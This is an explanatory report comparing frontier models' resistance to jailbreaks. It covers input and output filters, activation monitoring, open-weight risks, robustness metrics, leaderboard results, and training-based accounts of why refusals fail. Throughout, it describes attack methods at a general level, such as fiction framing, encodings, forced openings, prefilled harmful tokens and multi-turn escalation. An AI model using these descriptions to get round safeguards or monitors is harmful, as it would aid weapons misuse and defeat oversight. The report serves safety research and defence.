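# Why frontier AI models differ so much in resistance to jailbreaks

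## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the ways robustness is measured

The companies that build frontier AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a nerve agent or an attack on a power grid. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer meant it to refuse. Robustness is how hard a model is to jailbreak, and it differs widely among models of similar ability.

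Several factors could explain why frontier models differ in their resistance to jailbreaks. Developers train their models differently, run different filters around them, and put different amounts of effort into preventing jailbreaks. Some publish their model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, while others keep the weights on their own servers. Testers also use different methods, so part of the gap may come from the measurement. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of the safeguards an attacker must get past and of what a robustness figure measures.

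### Single answers and universal jailbreaks

The screenshots people often post of a chatbot writing something it should have refused to write are weak evidence that the same people could get sustained help with a weapon. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) distinguishes one-off toxic answers from universal jailbreaks, which consistently get harmful and accurate information out of a model. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

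Reusable jailbreaks are especially dangerous because serious harm takes many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its published report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, explains the reasoning. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help with troubleshooting, so frequent refusals or a ban would slow the work even if one answer got through. A cyberattack run through a model takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, OpenAI argues, the model does the task worse and the attacker's cost rises exponentially. A universal jailbreak removes that obstacle because the attacker can reuse it in every exchange.

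The argument is a hypothesis about how attackers work, and it has exceptions. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with four axes: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, its breadth (how many tasks it works on), how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic also allows a higher rating for a narrow, unreliable technique if even a single output can be harmful enough, for instance by revealing a critical and previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

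Between the stray answer and the universal jailbreak lies a good deal of middle ground. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about the company's Claude Fable 5 model, describes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only material that was probably harmless anyway, and narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour. Where "universal" begins depends on who is testing:

- At the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, require success on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in a single domain.
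- UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* applies the term to attacks that work across a range of malicious requests, and sets a strong one's accuracy against that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.
- OpenAI asked its outside testers for attacks that worked on multiple examples, as a first pass, and then tried those attacks on long cybersecurity tasks.

A count of universal jailbreaks from one of these studies therefore cannot simply be set beside a count from another.

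### One request on its way through a hosted model

A safeguard is any technical measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A model-level safeguard is a tendency to refuse that is trained into the model's weights. A system-level safeguard is a filter or monitor the provider runs around the model. Most system-level safeguards rely on classifiers, which are separate or attached models that label text or internal activity as allowed or forbidden.

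Suppose a user asks a chatbot to troubleshoot an experiment with a dangerous respiratory virus. The chatbot is closed-weight, meaning people can reach it only through the provider's service, so the provider controls every stage between question and answer. Companies run different checks, some of them at the same time, but the request can face five layers of safeguards.

**The input filter** comes first, checking the request before the model answers. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which sorts defences by stage, lists two common signals: how improbable the text is under a language model, which can expose machine-generated gibberish, and whether a guard model trained to detect harmful prompts flags it. Some systems also alter the prompt, for example by adding a safety instruction. A block doesn't always end the conversation. On Fable 5, Anthropic runs classifiers on every request and may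 pass a flagged one to its next-most-capable model.

**The model's trained refusal** is the next layer. If the virus question gets past the filter, the model itself may decline, or answer only the harmless part. OpenAI trains this behaviour separately from its classifiers so that the same trick is less likely to defeat both. Such training can also cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. A developer that trains a model to decline more virus questions will usually make it refuse some vaccine researchers as well.

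**Monitoring of reasoning and internal activity** happens while the model works. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before the visible answer, and the provider can check it. Timm and colleagues recommend this because the reasoning may show that the model is about to comply even when the final answer is in code or another language. A provider can also monitor the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes. In Sol and Terra, the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, the system pauses the text on the user's screen when it detects a suspicious pattern of activations. A separate check then decides whether the content is harmful, and the answer either resumes or stops for good. According to SC Media, Fable 5 similarly uses two stages, first screening internal activations for signs of misuse and then applying a classifier.

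**The output filter** examines what the model has written. OpenAI's version has two tiers and covers prompts as well as answers. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, so most conversations skip the second tier, which is slower and uses more compute. In that tier, a model trained to reason about safety rules matches the answer to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

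**Account review** covers a user's behavior over a longer period. Someone who asks a borderline question about viruses may be a student, but looks more suspicious after rephrasing it forty times. OpenAI sends accounts that cross set thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and may then restrict or ban them. Vetted laboratories and security teams can apply for "trusted access", which permits some sensitive work that is blocked for other users but keeps the monitoring and the blocks on the most dangerous help. The same question may therefore be treated differently depending on the account.

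These layers protect best when they fail for different reasons. A text filter may miss a request in an unusual encoding, but the model has to decode the request to answer it, and its activations may then reveal the attack. But UK AISI points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can read a language or encoding that a weaker monitor cannot.

Providers can also choose how cautious to make a classifier. Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still gets only harmless responses. It calls this buffer a "safety margin". Users experience it as over-refusal, although the classifier, not the model, blocks the requests.

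### What survives when the weights are public

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and change. The person running it may therefore be the attacker, which affects every layer of safeguards.

| Layer | Kind | With public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | System-level | The person running the model can leave it out |
| Trained refusal | Model-level | Comes with the download, but is cheap to remove |
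| Monitoring of reasoning and activity | System-level | The person running the model can switch it off |
| Output filter | System-level | The person running the model can leave it out |
| Account review | System-level | No provider account to review |

The only safeguard included in a downloaded model is its trained refusal, and UK AISI reports that basic techniques remove it with few resources. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) observes that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. However, a company cannot fix copies of the model already on other people's machines.

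Removing certain harmful material from the training data might give longer-lasting protection, because the model may never learn the dangerous skill. The protection then wouldn't depend on a refusal that someone could remove. UK AISI describes the evidence for this as early and says it is unclear how targeted or effective the method can be. In intermediate cases, providers keep the weights private but let customers train the model further on their own data, or offer a version without some of the usual filters. Either kind of access can open weaknesses that are hard to close. An open-weight model behind a company's own website may have all five layers, but a test of that website measures the service and not the downloadable file.

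### Kinds of attack

A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack changes after the attacker has seen the target's responses. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, describes the adaptive version as a loop in which the attacker tries an attack, observes the refusal, tweaks the attack and repeats. Using AI to write an attack does not make it adaptive. Under the definition Timm and colleagues use, a program that rewrites a prompt once, without seeing how the target reacts, is still static.

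Attacks also differ in length. A single-turn attack puts everything into one message, while a multi-turn attack spreads over a conversation and may start with innocent questions before escalating. Multi-turn attacks can be static or adaptive. In a static one, the attacker writes all the messages beforehand and sends them regardless of how the model replies. FAR.AI's tests include scripted follow-ups of this sort, while OpenAI's jailbreak test for GPT-5.6 uses attackers that probe, adapt and escalate over several turns.

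The choice between static and adaptive attacks depends partly on cost. Static attacks are cheap to run by the thousand and easy to repeat on every model, which makes them suitable for comparing companies. Adaptive attacks need a new search against each live target, but they can succeed where static ones fail, particularly against the best-defended models. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of the first version of its leaderboard because of their cost. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised AI chip) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of its own system.

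Tests also differ in which safeguards they include. OpenAI runs its multi-turn test on the model without its full production safeguards, so the test mainly measures how well the model has been trained to refuse. FAR.AI sends its attacks through each company's ordinary API, so they also face any filters the company has placed there. The same model could look weak in the first kind of test and strong in the second.

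### Three measures of robustness

**Attack success rate** is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack obtains real help. The rate depends on what counts as help. A reply that begins "Sure, here's how" and continues with generalities should not count, so FAR.AI's automated graders check three things: whether the answer complies, whether it addresses the original goal, and whether it contains enough of the specific harmful content. OpenAI has used a stricter test for cybersecurity, counting how many hacking tasks a jailbroken model completes, because a jailbreak that confuses the model is of little use to an attacker. Some developers instead publish a defender success rate, for which a higher number is better. Both rates measure resistance only to the attacks in the test and can be a poor guide to attacks that nobody tried.

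**Expert hours** measure how much skilled labour a red team needs to find a universal jailbreak. A red team is a group of people paid or authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Expert hours are UK AISI's usual measure, and they capture adaptive, inventive attacks that a fixed test leaves out. Davies calls the measure "a pretty rough metric". The time depends on who is attacking, what they have learned from earlier models and how much they can see. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6, its staff could read the exact policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. An ordinary attacker can see none of this and would probably need longer.

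**Cost to find a universal jailbreak** is the amount in dollars that an attacker should expect to pay for use of the model while searching for one. Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker with a limited budget and a large pool of ready-made attacks, who screens each one on a few requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred more, and stops at the first that proves universal. The measure is suited to estimating what a break would cost someone with the right tools but no special talent. Because it assumes the attacker already has those tools, Timm and colleagues regard the dollar figures as a fair comparison between models and not as a real-world price. If no attack in the pool succeeds, the method gives only a lower bound on the cost.

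The three measures can disagree and all be correct. A model may resist every attack in a fixed pool, yet an expert may still jailbreak it in an afternoon by inventing a new attack. None of the measures alone shows how much damage the model's answers would do. UK AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not track risk, since compliance does not establish that the information is accurate or that a novice could use it.

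### Why weapons and cyberattacks receive the most protection

Developers defend some subjects more heavily than others. Timm and colleagues judge that biological weapons and offensive hacking have received the most safeguard work. They chose their test domains partly for that reason, since a company whose defences fail there probably has weak defences elsewhere too. Their tests cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

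The first reason for the priority is the scale of the possible harm and what the models can now do. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk under its internal risk rules. At that level, the concern in biology and chemistry is that a model could help a novice make and use a known threat. Models have since become more capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI says that its later GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

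UK AISI suggests that a category with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because a strict filter hinders fewer legitimate users. Parts of biological misuse fit that description. Cybersecurity fits it badly, because much of it is dual use: the same skill serves attackers and defenders. A company scanning its own code for flaws and a criminal scanning someone else's may send nearly identical requests. Anthropic therefore sorts cyber requests into four bands, from prohibited to benign, and accepts that some of the work in between is legitimate or harmful depending on who is asking and with whose permission.

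A safeguard built for one subject may give no protection in another. A monitor trained on biology will not necessarily catch a request for malware, and Anthropic's cyber classifiers are not meant to cover fraud and scams that involve no hacking. The same model can be very hard to jailbreak for help with a pathogen and easy to jailbreak for something else, so robustness figures need to be reported by domain.

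## How large the differences are

In June and July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini at an average cost of under $300 each, but none for Claude or GPT. Other testers using different methods have also measured large gaps between models, though not always as wide.

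### How FAR.AI tested the models

Timm and colleagues began with 67 attack techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request on their own, for instance by placing it inside fiction. The other 44 strengthen an attack by adding, for example, a persona, an encoding or a scripted follow-up message. The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, so FAR.AI tested two samples. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice, without tailoring them to any one model.

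FAR.AI tried these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half of the requests ask for technical details with little or no legitimate use, and the other half are less technical but make the harmful purpose obvious. Two outside specialists reviewed each of the technical requests. They agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps more with ordinary industrial work. An attack counts as universal in a domain if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests, so it can't qualify on one type of request alone.

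Running every attack on every request would have taken over two million trials. FAR.AI instead screened the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Each attack faced eight requests per domain and went forward if it succeeded on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and again had to succeed on half.
3. Those that remained faced all 72 requests and had to succeed on 75%.

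The first stage may have eliminated some good attacks by chance, but probably not many, because an attack that works 75% of the time has about a 3% chance of failing it.

### Hundreds of jailbreaks for two models, none for the others

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Requests answered with no jailbreak (of 360) |
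|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. Where random attacks did well against a model, the expert's attacks nearly always did better, but they did not reveal a new kind of weakness.

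The last column of the table shows how the models responded without an attack. FAR.AI sent each request ten times and counted it as answered if even one reply gave real help. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one request in 360, and Grok 4.5 answered 15, or 4%. When FAR.AI asked the models to label the requests as harmful or harmless, all four labelled practically every request harmful or declined to rate it. So Grok and Gemini do recognise these requests and normally refuse them, but they often stop refusing once someone disguises or reframes the request.

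FAR.AI calculated the averages of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro by dividing its spending on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the $14,000 is only a lower bound. By these figures, a jailbreak for either of these two models costs at least 240 times as much as one for Grok and 50 times as much as one for Gemini. Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, which is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no jailbreaks for Grok or Gemini. The ratios then fall to between 69 and 139 for Grok and between 24 and 46 for Gemini. "A hundredfold" therefore fairly describes the gap between Grok and the strongest models, but the measured gap for Gemini is smaller.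 The models stay in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried, including thresholds for "universal" from 60% to 90%.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI gives an even lower average of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity alone, and says a person could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes of searching online. Its claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain overstates the result, since random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

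The previous generation of models showed the same split between companies. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, but Grok 4.3 was vulnerable, like its successor.

### How much the zeros prove

If 1,000 random attacks include no universal jailbreak, some may still exist, but they probably make up fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of this kind, compared with 63 in 1,000 for Grok 4.5.

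The zeros for Claude and GPT are credible for two reasons. First, models generally become harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning level but screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium one, so any unfairness favoured Grok and Gemini. Second, the automated graders are unlikely to have missed many successful jailbreaks of Claude and GPT. People labelled a sample of 600 responses by hand and, after a second review, found no real jailbreaks among the 200 from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The graders missed 24% of the real jailbreaks in the full sample, but all of those came from other models.

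The zeros in biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are less reliable, because the graders missed a third of the real biology jailbreaks in the sample. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would be credited with only 48, short of the 54 needed to count as universal. This error rate comes from just 60 responses, and some of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.3 did reach the threshold in biology. Still, both models may be weaker in biology than the counts suggest.

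A more serious limitation is that FAR.AI used only static attacks. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that Cisco researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. They gradually steered around the restrictions until the chatbots gave information about biological weapons. Cisco's result doesn't contradict FAR.AI's, because a successful conversation is not a universal jailbreak, but it suggests that a model may still be unsafe even if FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it.

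FAR.AI also did not check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate, so its counts measure compliance and not harm.

### Forty times the expert effort

UK AISI measures robustness by how much effort experts need to jailbreak a model. For certain categories of harmful request, its experts found a 40-fold difference in that effort between two models released six months apart. This finding comes from its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, including models released up to October 2025.

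The models in that comparison are older than the ones FAR.AI tested, and UK AISI did not set out to rank developers. The 40-fold figure could therefore reflect progress over time, a difference between companies, or both. Still, the human experts found a gap similar in size to the leaderboard's, so very large gaps are not limited to tests where the attacks are fixed in advance.

UK AISI also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. This finding is compatible with FAR.AI's zeros, because FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks don't include new ones that an expert might invent. The strongest safeguards make an attacker work far longer, but there is no evidence that they stop every attacker.

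### Gray Swan's tracker and contest

More recent models appear in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI testing company launched in December 2026. It covers 54 models in each of its chemical and biological tests, which use both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. Gray Swan reports the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards, so lower is better. These are its figures for three models from November:

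| Model | Developer | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1.4% | 2.9% |

An attempt was about four times as likely to break Gemini 4 Neon as GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, and about twice as likely on biological ones. These ratios are much smaller than FAR.AI's, partly because Gray Swan measures success per attempt, while FAR.AI counts only universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on most requests in a domain. If an attack works on 80% of requests to one model and 40% of requests to another, FAR.AI would count it only against the first. A moderate difference in success rates can therefore become a difference between hundreds of jailbreaks and none.

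An attacker who can retry may have good odds of success even when each attempt rarely works. If attempts were independent, ten tries would break Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards 44% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra's 13%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse the same request every time and an attacker can learn from each refusal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

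Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models whose names are hidden. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company had reopened its contest platform in October with $300,000 in prize money. The contest of 16 to 27 November covered 24 models. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break, and 11.4% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest, which is a 38-fold difference.

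The result also depends on who is attacking. In another set of contest figures, covering 26 models, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants achieved any breaks, but those participants achieved more than 157,000 in total.

The break rates in Gray Swan's contests do not measure weapons safeguards alone, because the contests collect prompt injections (attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads) as well as jailbreaks. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, which could create a conflict of interest, although Faisal reports that the company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts.

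### Newer models from Google and SpaceXAI

It is not clear whether Gemini 4 has narrowed the gap that FAR.AI found for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Gray Swan's tests, at least one Gemini 4 model was still behind OpenAI's latest models in November on both chemical and biological weapons. Those results can't be compared with FAR.AI's to measure progress, because the attacks, requests and units are all different. Measuring it fairly would require running the same test on both generations of Gemini. Google's position also depends on the type of attack. Faisal reports that its newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection.

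A single source shows signs of a large improvement for SpaceXAI. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security vendor, gives each model a security score called CASI, where higher is better. In July, scores for the latest flagship models ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3. In August, F5 Labs added Claude Fable 5 at the top of its board and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, in line with FAR.AI's results. But F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* also list a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, in third place with 93.31.

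If that score is a good guide, a company can move from the bottom of such a ranking to near the top with its next model. But a general security score could improve without much change in how a model handles weapons requests, so the result needs checking with a test like FAR.AI's.

### What an explanation has to fit

Differences in ability cannot explain the gap between developers. When F5 Labs compared flagship models in July, their average performance ranged from roughly 38% to 53%, a much narrower range than their security scores. The gap already existed in 2025, when *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* evaluated ten commercial models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk and found attack success rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for Mistral Small. Eight of the ten models were vulnerable more than 70% of the time to requests for help enhancing a material's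 dangerous properties.

Resistance also differs between domains, but the tests disagree about whether biology is better protected. FAR.AI's random attacks produced universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every domain except biology. Yet all three models in Gray Swan's November figures were slightly easier to jailbreak on biological weapons than on chemical ones. The two organisations used different requests, and FAR.AI's graders missed more jailbreaks in biology, which might account for some of the conflict. If FAR.AI's pattern is real, it would be hard to explain by a company's general attitude to safety, because the same company would have protected biology much better than other subjects.

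Robustness also changes over time, even without a new model release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, with no jailbreak involved. Most results stayed flat between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. This change in over-refusal is little direct evidence about jailbreak resistance, but it shows that a model's refusals can shift noticeably after release, so a robustness figure describes a model on the date of the test.

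Open models also trail closed ones in security. UK AISI puts them only four to eight months behind in capability, and F5 Labs reported in August that this gap was narrowing while the security gap stayed the same. In July, F5 Labs found that some open-weight models were catching up on security, while others were released with strong abilities and no guardrails. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI warns that an attacker can reuse one fixed piece of text across many harmful requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model.

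How a tester accesses the models can widen the measured gap. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally with no safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker could. This choice is realistic, but it means the index compares the full service for closed models with the model alone for open-weight ones.

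But public weights cannot explain FAR.AI's main result, because all four models on its leaderboard are closed-weight and all four companies could have put filters around their models.

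## The model's own training as the explanation

Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok all refuse nearly every plain request for help with a weapon, but they differ in how often they still refuse when the request is disguised. One explanation is that some developers have trained their models to refuse even disguised requests, while others have trained refusals that depend on familiar wording. Experiments support part of this explanation, because researchers have made a model several times harder to jailbreak by changing only its training.

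### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but little tendency to refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two small open-weight models, Llama 2 and Gemma, on 330 harmful requests. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 69% of them, and the base version of Gemma to 85%. The versions with safety training did so for 0% and 2%, respectively.

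Developers usually add refusals in two steps:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example conversations, including harmful requests paired with refusals. It then adjusts the model's weights so that each token of the refusal becomes more probable after that request.
2. In preference training, people or another AI model compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. The most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to predict those choices and then trains the main model to write responses that score well. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and directly makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

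The same two steps also teach the model to follow instructions and be useful. Developers often add a penalty for changing too much from the base model, so that safety training does not reduce general ability.

### What weak models do with a plain request

Without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of FAR.AI's 360 requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only one. All 16 answers were to technical questions that don't state a harmful purpose. Neither model answered any of the 180 requests whose wording makes the harmful purpose obvious.

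All four models also labelled practically every request harmful when Timm and colleagues asked them to judge it. But FAR.AI counted a blocked or refused labelling request as a "harmful" label, so part of this result could come from filters. To see how large that part might be, it helps to know how often each company's API blocked the plain requests before the model wrote anything. These figures average FAR.AI's two sets of requests:

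| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

The labels are almost no evidence about Claude itself, because the API may have blocked the labelling requests too. Gemini and Grok probably labelled the explosives and cyber requests themselves. But recognising the harm was not enough to prevent jailbreaks, as FAR.AI found many universal ones for both models in these domains.

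GPT-5.6 Sol's results on chemical weapons are the best evidence in the table for the training explanation. The API let 99% of the plain chemical requests through to the model, but none of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak in that domain. The model's trained refusal could have stopped them, but so could OpenAI's monitoring of Sol's internal activity, its output filters, or the API, if it blocks disguised requests more often than plain ones. The biology results favour the filter explanation, because biology is the only domain where Google and SpaceXAI blocked most requests and the only one where random search found no universal jailbreak for either company's model.

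The labelling test also can't show whether a successful jailbreak hid the harm from the model or the model detected the harm and answered anyway. In the test, the models were told to look for harm, and they judged the bare requests rather than the disguised versions.

### Two accounts of why refusal fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two failures of safety training, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, that roughly match these possibilities.

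Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text naturally, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests all at once. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing means breaking an instruction that looks harmless. Some attacks, for example, dictate how the response must open. A refusal would read oddly after such an opening, and the model has learned to avoid odd text. Wei and colleagues tried this on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. GPT-4 complied with 22% of them when the opening was enthusiastic, and with 6% when it was a plain greeting. The difference suggests that the content of the opening mattered, not just the presence of an extra instruction.

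Mismatched generalization arises because general training covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn to read an unusual encoding from internet text, while its safety examples contain only ordinary sentences. It can then decode an encoded request without having learned to refuse it. One such encoding succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 but only 3% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that was less vulnerable because it usually couldn't decode them.

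Wei and colleagues argued that bigger models would not solve either problem, because the conflict between objectives comes from what developers train for, and safety training has to cover each new ability. The researchers tested 28 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on each model. They could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained these models, so their two explanations remained hypotheses, supported mainly by the success of the attacks based on them.

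### The same requests in unfamiliar styles

A much larger test in April 2026 found that refusal still depends heavily on wording. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, had an AI model rewrite harmful requests from an industry benchmark in five literary or scholarly styles, keeping the aim of each request the same. Each attack was a single message, not tailored to the target model. Across 31 models, the success rate rose from 3.84% for the original requests to 55.75% for the benchmark as a whole (the results section gives 55.14% for the rewritten requests alone). The least effective style succeeded 37% of the time and the most effective about 65%.

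The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Success rate, all rewritten requests | Success rate, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 29.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% | 24.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.5% | 90.7% |
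| Grok 4.20 | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 88.9% |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models again did much better than Google's and SpaceXAI's, although the attacks differed from FAR.AI's and most of the models were older. A low rate on plainly worded requests was a poor predictor of how a model would handle the rewritten ones.

The absolute rates are probably too high. Three AI judges voted on each response and were told to call it unsafe whenever they were uncertain. Many of the requests also concerned less serious harms than weapons, and advice about elections had the highest success rate of any subject, at 69%. These problems affect every model, so they matter less for comparisons between models.

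The benchmark doesn't fully separate training from filters either. Galisai and colleagues tested the models through ordinary APIs, so Anthropic's classifiers may be why Claude gave in to none of the requests about weapons of mass destruction. Claude Opus 4.6 gave in to 26% of the cyber requests in the same test, which suggests that its protection was concentrated on particular subjects. The open-weight models are better evidence about training, provided that the companies hosting them hadn't added filters. In that case, differences between the models themselves explain why the rates for Qwen 3.5 27B, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2 ranged from 29% to 75%.

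### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi and colleagues found a more specific weakness in how models refuse. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96% of its responses to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. To test how much of its safety came from those openings alone, the researchers took the base model, which had no safety training, wrote the start of a refusal into its response, and let it continue. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

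The probabilities show why this is fragile. The chance that a model writes a particular harmful answer is the chance of its first token multiplied by the chance of the rest, given that first token. Suppose these are 0.6 and 0.9, for a total chance of 0.54. Training could reduce the first to 0.001 without changing the second, and the harmful answer would almost never appear. But an attacker who gets the model to produce that first token would still have a 0.9 chance of getting the rest.

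Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 and Gemma. They compared the predictions of each model's trained and base versions at every token, and most of the divergence was in the first few tokens. They then gave the trained Llama 2 the first five tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. It produced harmful content 42% of the time, rising to 57% when they supplied 40 tokens.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop a harmful response it has already begun. The example responses people write don't start with dangerous instructions and then switch to a refusal. In preference training, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely begins a harmful response, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Training changes a model most where its predictions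 are wrong. Once a response has begun "I cannot", the base model can already predict much of the rest, so training on the later tokens changes it little. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to a training signal that fades at later tokens.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues built 256 examples of the missing cases, in which a response starts to comply and then breaks off into a refusal, and trained Llama 2 further on them. When they again supplied five harmful tokens, the attack's success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. On the same set of requests, the success rate of an attack that appends computer-optimised text to the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model remained almost as useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model going from 51.8% to 49.5%.

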